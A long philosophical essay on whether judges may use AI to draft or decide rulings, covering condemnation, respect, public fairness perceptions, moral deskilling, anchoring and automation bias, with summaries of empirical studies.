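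In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), the philosopher Antony Duff argues that punishment should do more than express disapproval. It should communicate with the offender as a member of the community who can understand and respond. At trial, he is called to answer a charge. The sentence is meant to bring him to see what he did and repent, and serving it can be a way of apologising.

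Suppose a man drives home drunk and kills a cyclist. The judge hears from him and from the cyclist's widow, then tells him that he knew he was unfit to drive and put his own convenience above other people's lives. An AI could write the same words. The legislature has condemned drunk driving in general, but its members know nothing about this man. It seems that the community can condemn what he did only if someone who belongs to it has considered his act and judged it wrong, and in version D no one in the court has done so.

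A defender of D could answer that a state could authorise an AI to speak for it, as a company authorises its lawyer. But the lawyer passes on a view that the company holds or has trusted him to form. An AI sentencing this driver would announce a condemnation that perhaps nobody holds yet. The defender would have a better answer if a jury had convicted the driver, because the jurors would already have considered what he did, and an AI that only set the length of his sentence would remove less human judgment.

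Duff's account leaves a little more room for an AI, because the driver owes his apology to the widow and the community, who are human whoever sentences him. But he would have no one to respond to during sentencing. He could tell an AI that he was sorry, and it might shorten his sentence, but his remorse would not reach anyone in the court.

Not everyone thinks that punishment should condemn. Someone who values prison only because it deters crime or keeps dangerous people off the streets will see no loss in letting an AI decide sentences, provided it gets their length wrong no more often than a judge does.

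### The force behind the words

Even a ruling that condemns nobody may lead to force. In *Violence and the Word* (1986), the American legal scholar Robert Cover wrote that legal interpretation takes place "in a field of pain and death". A judge explains how she reads a text, and as a result someone loses his freedom, his property or his children. He observed that most prisoners walk quietly into prison because they know that guards will otherwise drag them there. A tenant ordered out of her flat will leave for a similar reason. Cover thought that judges could not honestly describe their work as interpretation alone.

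This suggests that when a judge sets violence in motion, she should do so knowingly and accept that it is her doing. An AI can't flinch from an eviction or accept it as its own doing. In version D, the bailiff who changes the locks carries out an order that no particular person chose to give.

Cover's essay also gives reasons to doubt that human judges take much responsibility for their rulings. Most people find it hard to hurt others, and he thought that courts overcome this reluctance by dividing the work. The judge never touches the prisoner, and the guard can tell himself that the judge gave the order. Judges who evict people every week may also stop thinking about it. An AI draft would add another way to avoid feeling responsible, because the judge could tell herself that the AI had recommended the eviction.

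It is not clear what a tenant gains when the judge finds an eviction order hard to give. If reluctance makes the judge more careful, that benefit already counts under the outcome view. If it doesn't affect the ruling, her discomfort is little consolation for losing a home. Still, many people would think badly of a manager who had software dismiss an employee, even when the dismissal was justified, because they think he should have had to do it himself. This objection is stronger when the harm is greater, so it matters a great deal for a life sentence, somewhat for an eviction and hardly at all for a parking fine.

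### Attention as a form of respect

The tenant may care less about the judge's conscience than about whether anyone listened. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by how it lets the people affected take part, which is by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, observe that on his view automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines cannot respond to reasons. They also quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who holds that law respects people by treating them as having "a view or perspective of their own to present".

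Current AI models respond to reasons at least in the sense that a new argument can change their answer, but they cannot give up anything in order to listen. A judge who spends twenty minutes on the tenant's account of her hospital stay cannot spend them on anyone else, and people often take giving up time in this way as a sign that they matter. An AI can read every page of the tenant's medical records while taking almost no time away from anyone else.

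But the tenant might reasonably prefer an AI that read the records to a judge who didn't. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, mention that Richard Posner, the appeals judge who saw no deception in clerk-written rulings, retired partly because he thought judges often showed disdain for people without lawyers. An overworked judge might send the tenant a form letter stating that the court has considered her arguments and finds no good cause. An AI's ruling that discusses her illness, her silence and the landlord's position is a more serious response to her arguments than that letter. So the argument about attention gives courts a reason to want attentive judges, and it may count against a careless judge as much as against a machine.

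### The dignity of the office

Tamez and Symons (2026) consider the dignity of a judge's office, as distinct from the dignity that every human being has, which no technology can take away. Judges acquire the dignity of office by appointment or election and can lose it by behaving badly. It also depends on other people's respect and on context. For example, if a stranger who doesn't know that Cynthia is an appeal judge spits near her feet while she is on her way to lunch, he insults her but not her office.

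Tamez and Symons think that judges earn much of this respect by giving reasons. If AI tools supply the reasons, a judge may become an overseer of a machine's output. She may look passive if she relies on the tool, and defensive or irrational if she rejects its advice. Better tools would make this problem worse, because a judge would need a very good explanation for overruling a very accurate system. Tamez and Symons do not want courts to reject AI, but they want tools that explain their suggestions, judges trained to question them, and a human who makes the final decision.

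They consider the objection that some loss of status for judges is worth accepting for fairer outcomes and fewer people in prison. They reply that the benefits are still too small and uncertain, and that the tools reduce sentencing to a question of risk. This is a reasonable criticism of risk scores, their main concern. It is a weaker reply to models that apply legal rules more consistently than judges do, and it will weaken further if AI improves.

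Judges' standing also cannot matter more, for its own sake, than the interests of the people they judge. Sparing a judge embarrassment would be a poor reason to give a man in prison for not using a more accurate system. Tamez and Symons have a better argument when they describe the dignity of judges as part of society's "critical social infrastructure". People may accept rulings they dislike because they respect the office. But this is a claim about effects, so it could turn out to be false.

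### When conventions change

Tamez and Symons also point to the robes, the oaths and the title "Your Honor", which elevate the office in the public's eyes. These are conventions, which change. Anderson and Pildes say that the meaning of an act depends on how it fits with a community's other norms and practices, so the person acting does not control it. A white man at a hotel who hands his car keys to a black man in a business suit, assuming he is the valet, has insulted him whatever he intended.

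Public opinion does not settle what a ruling expresses either. American men used to compliment women at work on their looks, and most people thought this was respectful until feminists pointed out that it treated women as decoration. Anderson and Pildes think the habit was insulting before people generally recognised it. So a majority could be mistaken about whether AI judges are insulting, whichever view it held.

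Some of the offence that AI judges cause today may therefore come from their novelty. Engel (2026) remarks in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people have had thousands of years of practice dealing with human decision-makers and almost none with language models. In thirty years, people may take most everyday disputes to AI systems and find them patient and thorough. A tenant might then feel insulted if the court sent her to a tired human judge instead.

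Condemnation is less likely to change in this way. New conventions could alter how a community shows its disapproval, but not create disapproval where nobody disapproved. A sad song can move a listener even if no sad person wrote it, but the drunk driver has reason to take a reproach less seriously if he learns that nobody in court was making it.

Judges' signatures depend on convention too. Readers take a signature to mean that the judge considered the case and stands behind the reasons. Suppose the tenant's ruling includes the sentence "I have carefully weighed the tenant's illness against her failure to give notice." This is true in versions A and B but false in C, where the text is the same but the judge weighed nothing. People who hold the outcome view have to count that as a defect if they care whether a ruling is true, but nobody could find it by reading the ruling.

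So a hidden AI draft does the most damage when the judge signs it without thinking about the case. The tenant suffers an expressive harm even if she never finds out, because the judge has treated her case as not worth considering. If this became common and people learned of it, they would also have less reason to trust the signatures of judges who had considered the cases before them.

### What people think of AI judges

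Whether people feel respected by an AI court is a question about perceived legitimacy. Engel thinks such legitimacy depends mainly on trust, because citizens can seldom check for themselves how officials use their power.

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had 1,710 people in the United States read about a man who lost his case. Depending on the version, he had sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The descriptions also varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the factors. Every decision-maker was described as very good at the job. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and a decision process that people could follow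 raised them by 0.31.

The gap was 0.56 for manslaughter, 0.41 for bail and 0.35 for the camera. The expressive argument predicts this order, but the differences were not statistically significant. If people objected to AI judges mainly because machines cannot condemn, the gap should have been much larger for manslaughter than for the camera. A hearing seemed to help a human judge more (0.47 points) than an algorithm (0.13 points), but this difference was not significant either. An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges more because they expected them to be accurate and thorough than because they expected them to understand John or let him speak. If so, public discomfort is weaker evidence that rulings need a human voice, because people may give up their preference once they see that the machine is accurate.

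In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, a Max Planck Institute study, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people, with quotas to match the German population by age, gender and education. Each participant read three letters in which public authorities refused an Afghan asylum seeker a move to a centre nearer his sister, a mother a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and a student a place on a master's course. Half of the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also gave different kinds of reasons.

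The table gives Henning and Langenbach's estimates of how fair people found each kind of letter on a 7-point scale, compared with a human decision without reasons. The estimates control for the type of case and participants' backgrounds.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
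| The general criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| The criteria and why this applicant lost | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Giving reasons specific to the person closed about two-thirds of the gap between human and automated decisions. It closed almost all of the gap in the university case, but a clear gap remained for daycare. An automated letter that explained why the applicant lost scored 0.24 points higher than an official's letter that only cited the regulations, though Henning and Langenbach did not test that difference. In the university case, however, people thought an official's form letter was about as fair as an official's individual explanation, so an official's signature alone can sometimes make a decision seem much fairer.

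These were administrative decisions with no hearing and no blame, so they are a better guide to the tenant's case than to the drunk driver's. The participants had also lost nothing themselves, and someone who has just lost her flat may react differently to a good explanation from a machine.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing version C. In two experiments, 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants read that the judge's review was either thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a talk on the research. They again thought the algorithm less fair than the human. Human review removed the gap, even when the reviewer gave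 the recommendation minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a bad automated system look legitimate. Their result is a good reason to distinguish perceived legitimacy from actual legitimacy. If the two were the same, a state could make an AI court legitimate by hiring people to sign its rulings. Engel notes that managing public perception is a classic task of government, so some governments might be tempted to do this.

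Other evidence suggests that people do mind when they learn about AI help. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites, found that people who disclose using AI lose some of others' trust. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a study in which the public trusted judges who relied on their own expertise more than judges with AI assistance. These results look worse for AI help than the experiments on human review, perhaps because they concern trust in a person rather than the fairness of a procedure. In an American study that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises, people generally preferred human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

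None of these experiments tested version B. They mostly concern algorithms that recommend or make decisions, so they don't show how people would react to a judge who openly used AI only for the wording. They do suggest that courts could meet resistance, and that hearings and better explanations would reduce some of it.

### A parking fine, an eviction and a prison sentence

If machines decided parking fines, little of expressive value would be lost. A driver who overstayed by twenty minutes wants a correct decision and an easy way to challenge it, and few drivers want a stranger's considered view of their conduct. Engel notes that traffic lights replaced policemen long ago, and hardly anyone feels insulted by a red light. Versions B and D are both acceptable here, while C only adds a signature that serves no purpose.

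In the tenant's case, version B keeps what matters. The judge listened to the tenant, weighed her illness and knowingly ordered the eviction, and all of that is still true when an AI words the ruling. The judge should read the draft and remove any sentences that misdescribe her deliberation. Version C fails because the judge's signature implies to the tenant that someone considered her case when nobody did.

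How much D insults the tenant depends on facts outside the ruling, such as why the legislature adopted the AI. If it did so because the AI judged more accurately, and the AI answers the arguments she made, the insult is small and may fade as people get used to such courts. If it wanted to spend as little as possible on people like her, the insult is real even if the ruling is good.

In the drunk driver's case, the objection to D is much stronger and does not depend on novelty or on the AI's error rate. Version C is even worse, because the judge signs a condemnation she has not formed. Version B is permissible if the judge has reached the condemnation herself, because she can sincerely adopt an AI's sentences, as a person can sincerely read out an apology that someone else drafted. But she would do better to write the words she addresses to the driver and the widow, because the people listening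 would have less reason to believe her if an AI had written them.

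## Moral deskilling: what judges lose when they stop writing

Suppose a judge writes her own remarks to the drunk driver and the widow but leaves the rest of her rulings to an AI. Even if each ruling is as good as the one she would have written, and she sincerely agrees with it, she may be worse at deciding cases after ten years. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) calls this kind of loss moral deskilling. She was writing about soldiers and automated weapons, but judges also have to make grave decisions that no rule fully settles.

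### How people learn to judge

Vallor starts from Aristotle, who thought that people become honest or brave by doing honest or brave things, much as they learn a craft. At first they copy someone who is already good at it. With repetition they learn to see for themselves whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. Aristotle called this ability to see what a particular situation requires, and to act on it, *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Someone may have the skill and still behave badly, because she is unreliable or cares about the wrong things. But without the skill, even a person who wants to do right will often fail.

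When machines take over the decisions through which people learn a skill, those who have it may lose it for lack of practice, and newcomers may never acquire it. Vallor thinks it would be a loss if nobody knew how to use force ethically, even if military machines made fewer mistakes than the best-trained soldiers. She thinks it would also be a loss if machines made every beautiful object and no human could make one. She doesn't claim that all technology deskills its users. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, so people have to assess each tool case by case.

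Vallor extended the argument to civilian life in a 2015 article, which *Rituals and Machines* (2019) reconstructs. Nurses learn to comfort patients by caring for them and noticing how they respond. A robot that did all the caring would end that learning. One that only did the heavy lifting would leave nurses more time for it, and she welcomes robots of that kind.

Judges get much of their practice at judging from writing opinions. The tenant's case shows how a judge might find that her opinion "will not write". She thinks the tenant should lose, and begins a sentence saying that the tenant could have told the landlord about her illness. She looks in her notes for the evidence and finds that the tenant was unconscious for the first two weeks. Now the judge has to decide whether silence during the other ten weeks is enough for the tenant to lose, which she had not thought to ask. An AI's draft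 might deal with the point in a subordinate clause, and she could read past it without noticing that there was anything to decide.

*Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, an article on American appeal courts, rejects the idea that judges can decide just as well without writing. It also warns that long, formulaic opinions may harm the decision and says that a short one can be better. So a judge who pastes in standard paragraphs about illness gets little practice either, even if she writes alone as in version A. Vallor likewise accepts that checklists and decision trees can deskill people without automation.

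### Judges who never learned to draft

New judges who start using AI may not have the years of writing practice that experienced judges have. In countries such as Germany and France, many judges go to the bench soon after their legal training, so they learn to write rulings mainly by writing them. In the United States, clerks get some of this practice before they become lawyers, and sometimes judges. If they ask an AI for the first draft, they get less practice at the part of the work from which a beginner learns most. In a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Judge Wingate wrote that his clerk had used AI as a "foundational drafting assistant" on an order he later withdrew.

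American judges have relied on clerks' drafts for generations, and a contributor to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that nobody called this an abdication of judicial authority. If signing other people's drafts destroyed a judge's skill, it should have done so by now. Perhaps it has done some damage, but most of these judges wrote for years as lawyers before anyone drafted for them. Writing the draft also trains the clerk, so the skill stays somewhere in the profession even if the judge's declines, whereas an AI's draft trains neither the judge nor a clerk.

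Courts could try to teach judgment directly. An appeal judge mentioned in the Daily Journal piece helped teach legal philosophy to new judges using Shakespeare. Vallor doubts that study is enough, or that simulations can reproduce the moral weight of a real decision. A trainee judge writing a practice ruling on an invented eviction knows that no one will lose a home if she gets it wrong.

### How much practice a supervisor needs

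Vallor thinks that someone is fit to overrule a machine only if she has often made the same kind of decision herself and learned from her mistakes. In the 2015 article, Vallor makes the stronger claim that a supervisor with legitimate authority "must have more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee" (quoted in Hovd 2023, *Tools of war and virtue*). If that were right, a judge would lose her authority over an AI as soon as it became wiser than she was.

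A judge can oversee an AI's drafts without being able to write better ones, if they can notice when a draft is wrong. Film critics can recognise a bad film without having made one, and Hovd points out that the US Congress oversees an army whose work most civilians have never done. But critics see films by many directors and argue with other critics. A judge who reads only one model's drafts may come to think that the interpretation of "good cause" in those drafts is simply what the phrase means.

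Hovd mainly objects that moral skill comes from the whole of a person's life. Vallor admires Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American soldiers during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Hovd thinks Thompson owed his courage at least partly to his upbringing. His family valued integrity and denounced racism in the segregated South, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Someone with such a background might supervise automated weapons well without much experience of war.

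The objection has some force for judges, since a judge can understand from ordinary life why a sick woman might be too ashamed to tell her landlord that she can't pay. But ordinary life gives a judge less practice in keeping an open mind until the landlord has spoken, or in treating this tenant the same way as the one she evicted last month. Hovd also thinks that technology is more likely to weaken an institution's capacities than an individual's character. A court that had halved its staff because an AI did the drafting could not go back to drafting without it, even if every remaining judge still wrote well.

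### Adopting the right answer without understanding it

Suppose the model is better than the judge at recognizing "good cause," and she knows it. She adopts its drafts because they come from the model, and all of them are correct. Philosophers discuss similar cases as moral testimony, which means taking someone else's word on a moral question. People readily take someone's word on train times and medicines, but many find it odd to believe that an act is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) considers several explanations, including that relying on such testimony may damage a person's character and that people should use their own moral understanding.

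Hills is the best-known defender of the second explanation. According to *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she takes moral understanding to consist of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Someone can therefore know that an act is wrong without understanding why. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one.

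Suppose an AI drafts a correct ruling that counts a tenant's three months of silence against them. In the next case, the tenant was silent for three months because she was in a coma. In another, the tenant told the caretaker, who forgot to pass it on. A judge who understands why silence counted against the first tenant can see that it doesn't count against the one in a coma, and that the caretaker case is harder. Without that understanding, the judge would have to ask the AI again, even knowing that the first ruling was correct.

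A blog post on Hills's view, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives people knowledge but not understanding. It denies, however, that they would do better to ignore testimony they know to be reliable. This is surely right about the judge. If she ignored good advice to develop her own understanding, and wrongly evicted the tenant as a result, she would treat the tenant very badly. As *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains, some philosophers also worry that people who do the right thing on someone's say-so deserve no moral credit, but the tenant has no reason to care how much credit her judge deserves.

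The tenant can care whether the judge meant the reasons she signed. Judges do defer to others. A trial judge follows a binding precedent even if she finds it baffling, and she can explain that the higher court has authority over her. The model has no such authority, only a good record. If that record is the judge's real reason, she would honestly have to write that there was no good cause because a system that is usually right produced that answer. Few appeal courts would accept that explanation, and if she signs the model's legal argument instead, she is presenting reasons she cannot vouch for. So she lacks something her office requires, even though her rulings are correct.

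The judge may be able to get moral understanding from the draft. Unlike a friend who says only "that would be wrong", a draft ruling comes with an explanation, and following an explanation is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Giving one is harder. Most people can follow a textbook proof that they could never have found, and many who think they followed it cannot reproduce it the next day. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* adds that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A judge who has been seriously ill, or who watched the tenant try to explain her silence, may understand something that the draft doesn't mention.

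### Doctors after three months with AI

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI arrived and the three months after.

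The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and something else may have changed during that winter. In a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result contested, partly because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is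 hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. They may instead have looked less carefully. Zhou mentions a study of such software in which users moved their eyes less over the screen. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers contrary evidence, and *Endoscopy*'s editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the results as reassuring.

Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from weighing an illness against a landlord's need for rent. Doctors also get feedback that judges lack. A laboratory can tell a doctor whether a growth was an adenoma, but most rulings never reach an appeal court, and a judge seldom hears what became of the people she evicted. By Vallor's own account, practice builds skill only with feedback, so experience on the bench may teach judges less than experience in medicine teaches doctors. The car accident experiment gives this doubt some support,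 because some of the federal judges decided against even Wyoming's firm rule. Those judges may be much better at applying a phrase like "good cause", but the experiment did not test that.

### Reasoning after the AI has gone

Controlled experiments on reasoning also find losses and suggest what causes them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems. Some had a chatbot, GPT-5, that already had the answers. The researchers then took it away without warning and set three more problems.

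In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. The gap was inflated because the researchers had excluded participants who did badly in the first part, and the chatbot had helped some weak ones stay in. A second experiment, which analysed 585 people, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. Chatbot users then solved 71%, against 77% for those who had worked alone, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

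The second experiment also asked people how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Final problems solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked mainly for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% |
| Had it but did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% |

The people in the first three rows chose how to use the chatbot, so their choices may reflect existing differences between them. Those who ignored it did better than people who never had it, though the chatbot can hardly have helped them. Participants also got the same pay however many problems they solved, and the study took about 15 minutes, so a judge has stronger reasons to keep trying.

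Other studies found a similar pattern. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which high-school students practised mathematics better with an unrestricted chatbot but did worse afterwards than students who had no chatbot. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm. In another trial, programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. The review also cites a study that found no loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked an AI for help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

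*Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people wrote essays alone, with a search engine or with a chatbot. The more help they had, the less connectivity their brains showed, but this does not establish that they had less skill afterwards. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) measured what people had learned. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without, and then took tests without help. Students with AI scored higher, by 0.27 standard deviations according to an earlier version of the paper. A week later, those who had used AI as a tutor kept their gains, while the gains of those who had let it write for them faded. This does not show that the second group ended up worse than students who never had AI.

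### An experiment with law students

The evidence closest to judging is a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The problem concerned restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and summarise the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI. All the students then answered questions and spent up to an hour applying the rule to new facts, with no AI. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise their work with AI.

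The researchers preregistered a prediction that students who began with AI would struggle once they lost it. Instead, those students wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on the new facts without help. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast interview, the co-author Daniel Schwarcz explains that the advantage on the new facts disappears once the researchers control for the quality of the first summary. Students who understood the rule better applied it better, whether or not AI had helped them understand it.

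The result is good news for a judge who asks an AI to explain an unfamiliar statute and then writes the ruling herself. In Version B, by contrast, the judge does the thinking and the AI does the writing. The final stage of the trial was a little closer to Version B, and its results were worse. AI revision improved weak drafts but damaged some of the strong ones. Schwarcz suspects that tired students failed to notice when the AI made a precise sentence vague. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that some strong law students in an earlier trial also did worse with AI, which the researchers called "falling asleep at the wheel".

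None of these experiments involved judges, and none lasted longer than a few months. Schwarcz considers the effect on lawyers' long-term development the biggest risk, and says there are still no data on it. The paper also warns that lawyers who delegate too much may never learn "to sit with a hard question". The experiments support the narrower claim that people learn less when AI produces the answer than when it helps them understand. In judging, the answer includes the reasons, so there is cause to worry about a judge who never writes any. Any estimate of how much skill she would lose, or how quickly, would be a guess.

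### If the skill is no longer needed

People can lose a skill to a machine without much harm only if they value the skill solely for its results and the machine keeps working. Few people mind that drivers can no longer read paper maps, and judges' skills might fade too if AI rulings become better than human ones. But the pilots of Air France flight 447 needed to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected. A court might need human judgment when a legislature passes an unusual statute, a supplier withdraws its model, or somebody suspects that the model is biased in tenant cases.

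Somebody also has to know what a good ruling is. Volokh's contest needs a panel of experienced judges, which would be hard to find after machines had written every opinion for thirty years. Scores on old test cases would still be available, but they would measure agreement with an earlier generation of judges.

AI could also make judges better. Vallor suggests that it could give soldiers feedback on their habits, and judges need such feedback more than most professionals. A court's system might show a judge that, in her last 200 eviction cases, she had accepted illness as an excuse twice as often from tenants who had a lawyer. It could argue the losing side before she signs a ruling, or give her ten variations on a case and ask where her view changes. A judge who worked this way might be wiser after ten years than one who had written alone. But Vallor goes too far in *AI and the Automation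 of Wisdom* (2017) when she calls support for the growth of human wisdom the only acceptable use of AI, since a machine that corrects parking fines is useful even if nobody becomes wiser.

A defender of the outcome view can accept nearly all of this. If using AI today makes rulings worse in twenty years, anyone who judges courts by their rulings should count that against using it. The tenant can hardly object to a sound ruling because drafting it with AI left her judge slightly less practised for the next case, and courts do not exist to give judges opportunities for virtue. By itself, then, the deskilling argument is about the long-run quality of a court's work, which matters to everyone who may need the court, and it does not show that any particular ruling is illegitimate.

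The argument does bear on legitimacy, though indirectly. On the other accounts, version B is acceptable because the judge decides the case, believes the reasons and can defend them. After years of accepting drafts, she may still attend the hearing, form an impression, ask for a ruling and read it. But if she can no longer tell a good reason from a fluent one, she will accept the draft even when it contradicts her impression. Version B has then become version C, although the court's procedures are the same and she honestly believes that she is deciding. The legislature gave its power to a judge who no longer uses it, and she can only repeat the draft when an appeal court questions her reasoning. Her review may even add errors to a good model's drafts.

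### What this means for versions B, C and D

Version B is acceptable for a judge who already knows how to write a ruling and still does so regularly. Which parts she hands over matters more than how much. The history of the rent payments is like the nurse's heavy lifting, and she loses little by leaving it to an AI. But if she was wrong about the case, she would discover it while writing the paragraph on why three months of silence rules out good cause. A judge in her first years on the bench should write that paragraph herself in any contested case, even if the AI would do it better, as long as she can compare her version with the AI's before she issues the ruling, so that the tenant isn't harmed by her inexperience.

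Version C gives the judge no practice. It also hides her loss of skill, because her record shows thousands of signed rulings and a court might promote her based on them.

In version D, nobody pretends that judges are still practising their skills. A legislature could reasonably decide that its judges need not be good at evictions, as it might with parking fines. But the safeguards that make D more acceptable, such as a fresh hearing before a human judge and regular tests of the model, depend on people who have decided evictions themselves. If the AI decides every case at first instance, the appeal judges will eventually have no such experience. So a state that adopts D has to keep some evictions for human judges. If the AI is more accurate, some tenants and landlords in those cases will lose when they should have won, so that everyone else can have a competent appeal, and it may be fairest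 to ask for volunteers to have their cases heard this way.

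## How a judge can use AI drafts and remain the author

Version B depends on the judge deciding the tenant's case herself. Years of accepting AI drafts could weaken her ability to do so, but version B can also turn into version C in a single case. If she reads the AI's draft before making up her mind, she may adopt its outcome while believing that she is only checking the wording.

### How far a first draft decides

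Anchoring is the pull of a first proposal on a later judgment. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

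Legal training does not remove the effect. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies that found it in judges and other lawyers. In one, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals throw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who threw a 3 chose about five months on average, and those who threw a 9 chose about eight. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* mentions an older study of 167 American federal magistrate judges. Some first ruled on a baseless request to dismiss an injury claim for being worth less than $75,000. They awarded the injured man about $880,000 on average, while judges who had not seen the request awarded about $1.25 million.

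Unlike a throw of the dice, a draft ruling contains arguments. If a good argument for eviction persuades the judge, nothing has gone wrong. The problem is the influence the draft has only because it came first, which would have favoured the tenant if the AI had happened to draft for her. A Thomson Reuters column on AI first drafts suggests that this influence is especially strong because the draft is plausible and well organised. But the experiments all measured numbers, such as months or dollars, so they don't show how far a draft would sway a judge on a yes-or-no question like an eviction.

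### Approving what the machine suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

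Judges do not always follow machines, though. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether to give a judge a risk score before bail decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the scores did not significantly improve the decisions, partly because the judge often disregarded them. A draft ruling is harder to disregard than a score, because a judge who rejects the draft has to write another.

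The best evidence on how people check AI prose comes from *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about their opinions on political questions. An AI wrote its own version of each paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their view. The participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

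Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which were which. The AI versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and 4.5 points more extreme. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet they had approved the text. Warning them beforehand made no reliable difference. The distortion varied with how much the AI had to work from.

| What the writer gave the AI | Average shift in how readers saw the writer (points out of 100) |
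|---|---|
| Only a rating of how far they agreed | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | 10.2 |
| A full paragraph to improve | 6.0 |
| A full paragraph to rewrite | 4.8 |

A judge who jots down an outcome and three reasons and asks an AI for a ruling is in the same position as the survey participants who supplied bullet points. She has stronger reasons than they did to read the draft carefully, but she also has more drafts to read.

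AI help can change the writer's opinions as well as her prose. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. The texts of those who had the assistant leaned towards that side, as did their answers in a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this may happen. People in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. A judge could likewise strike out every bad sentence in a draft and still never consider a point that the draft left out.

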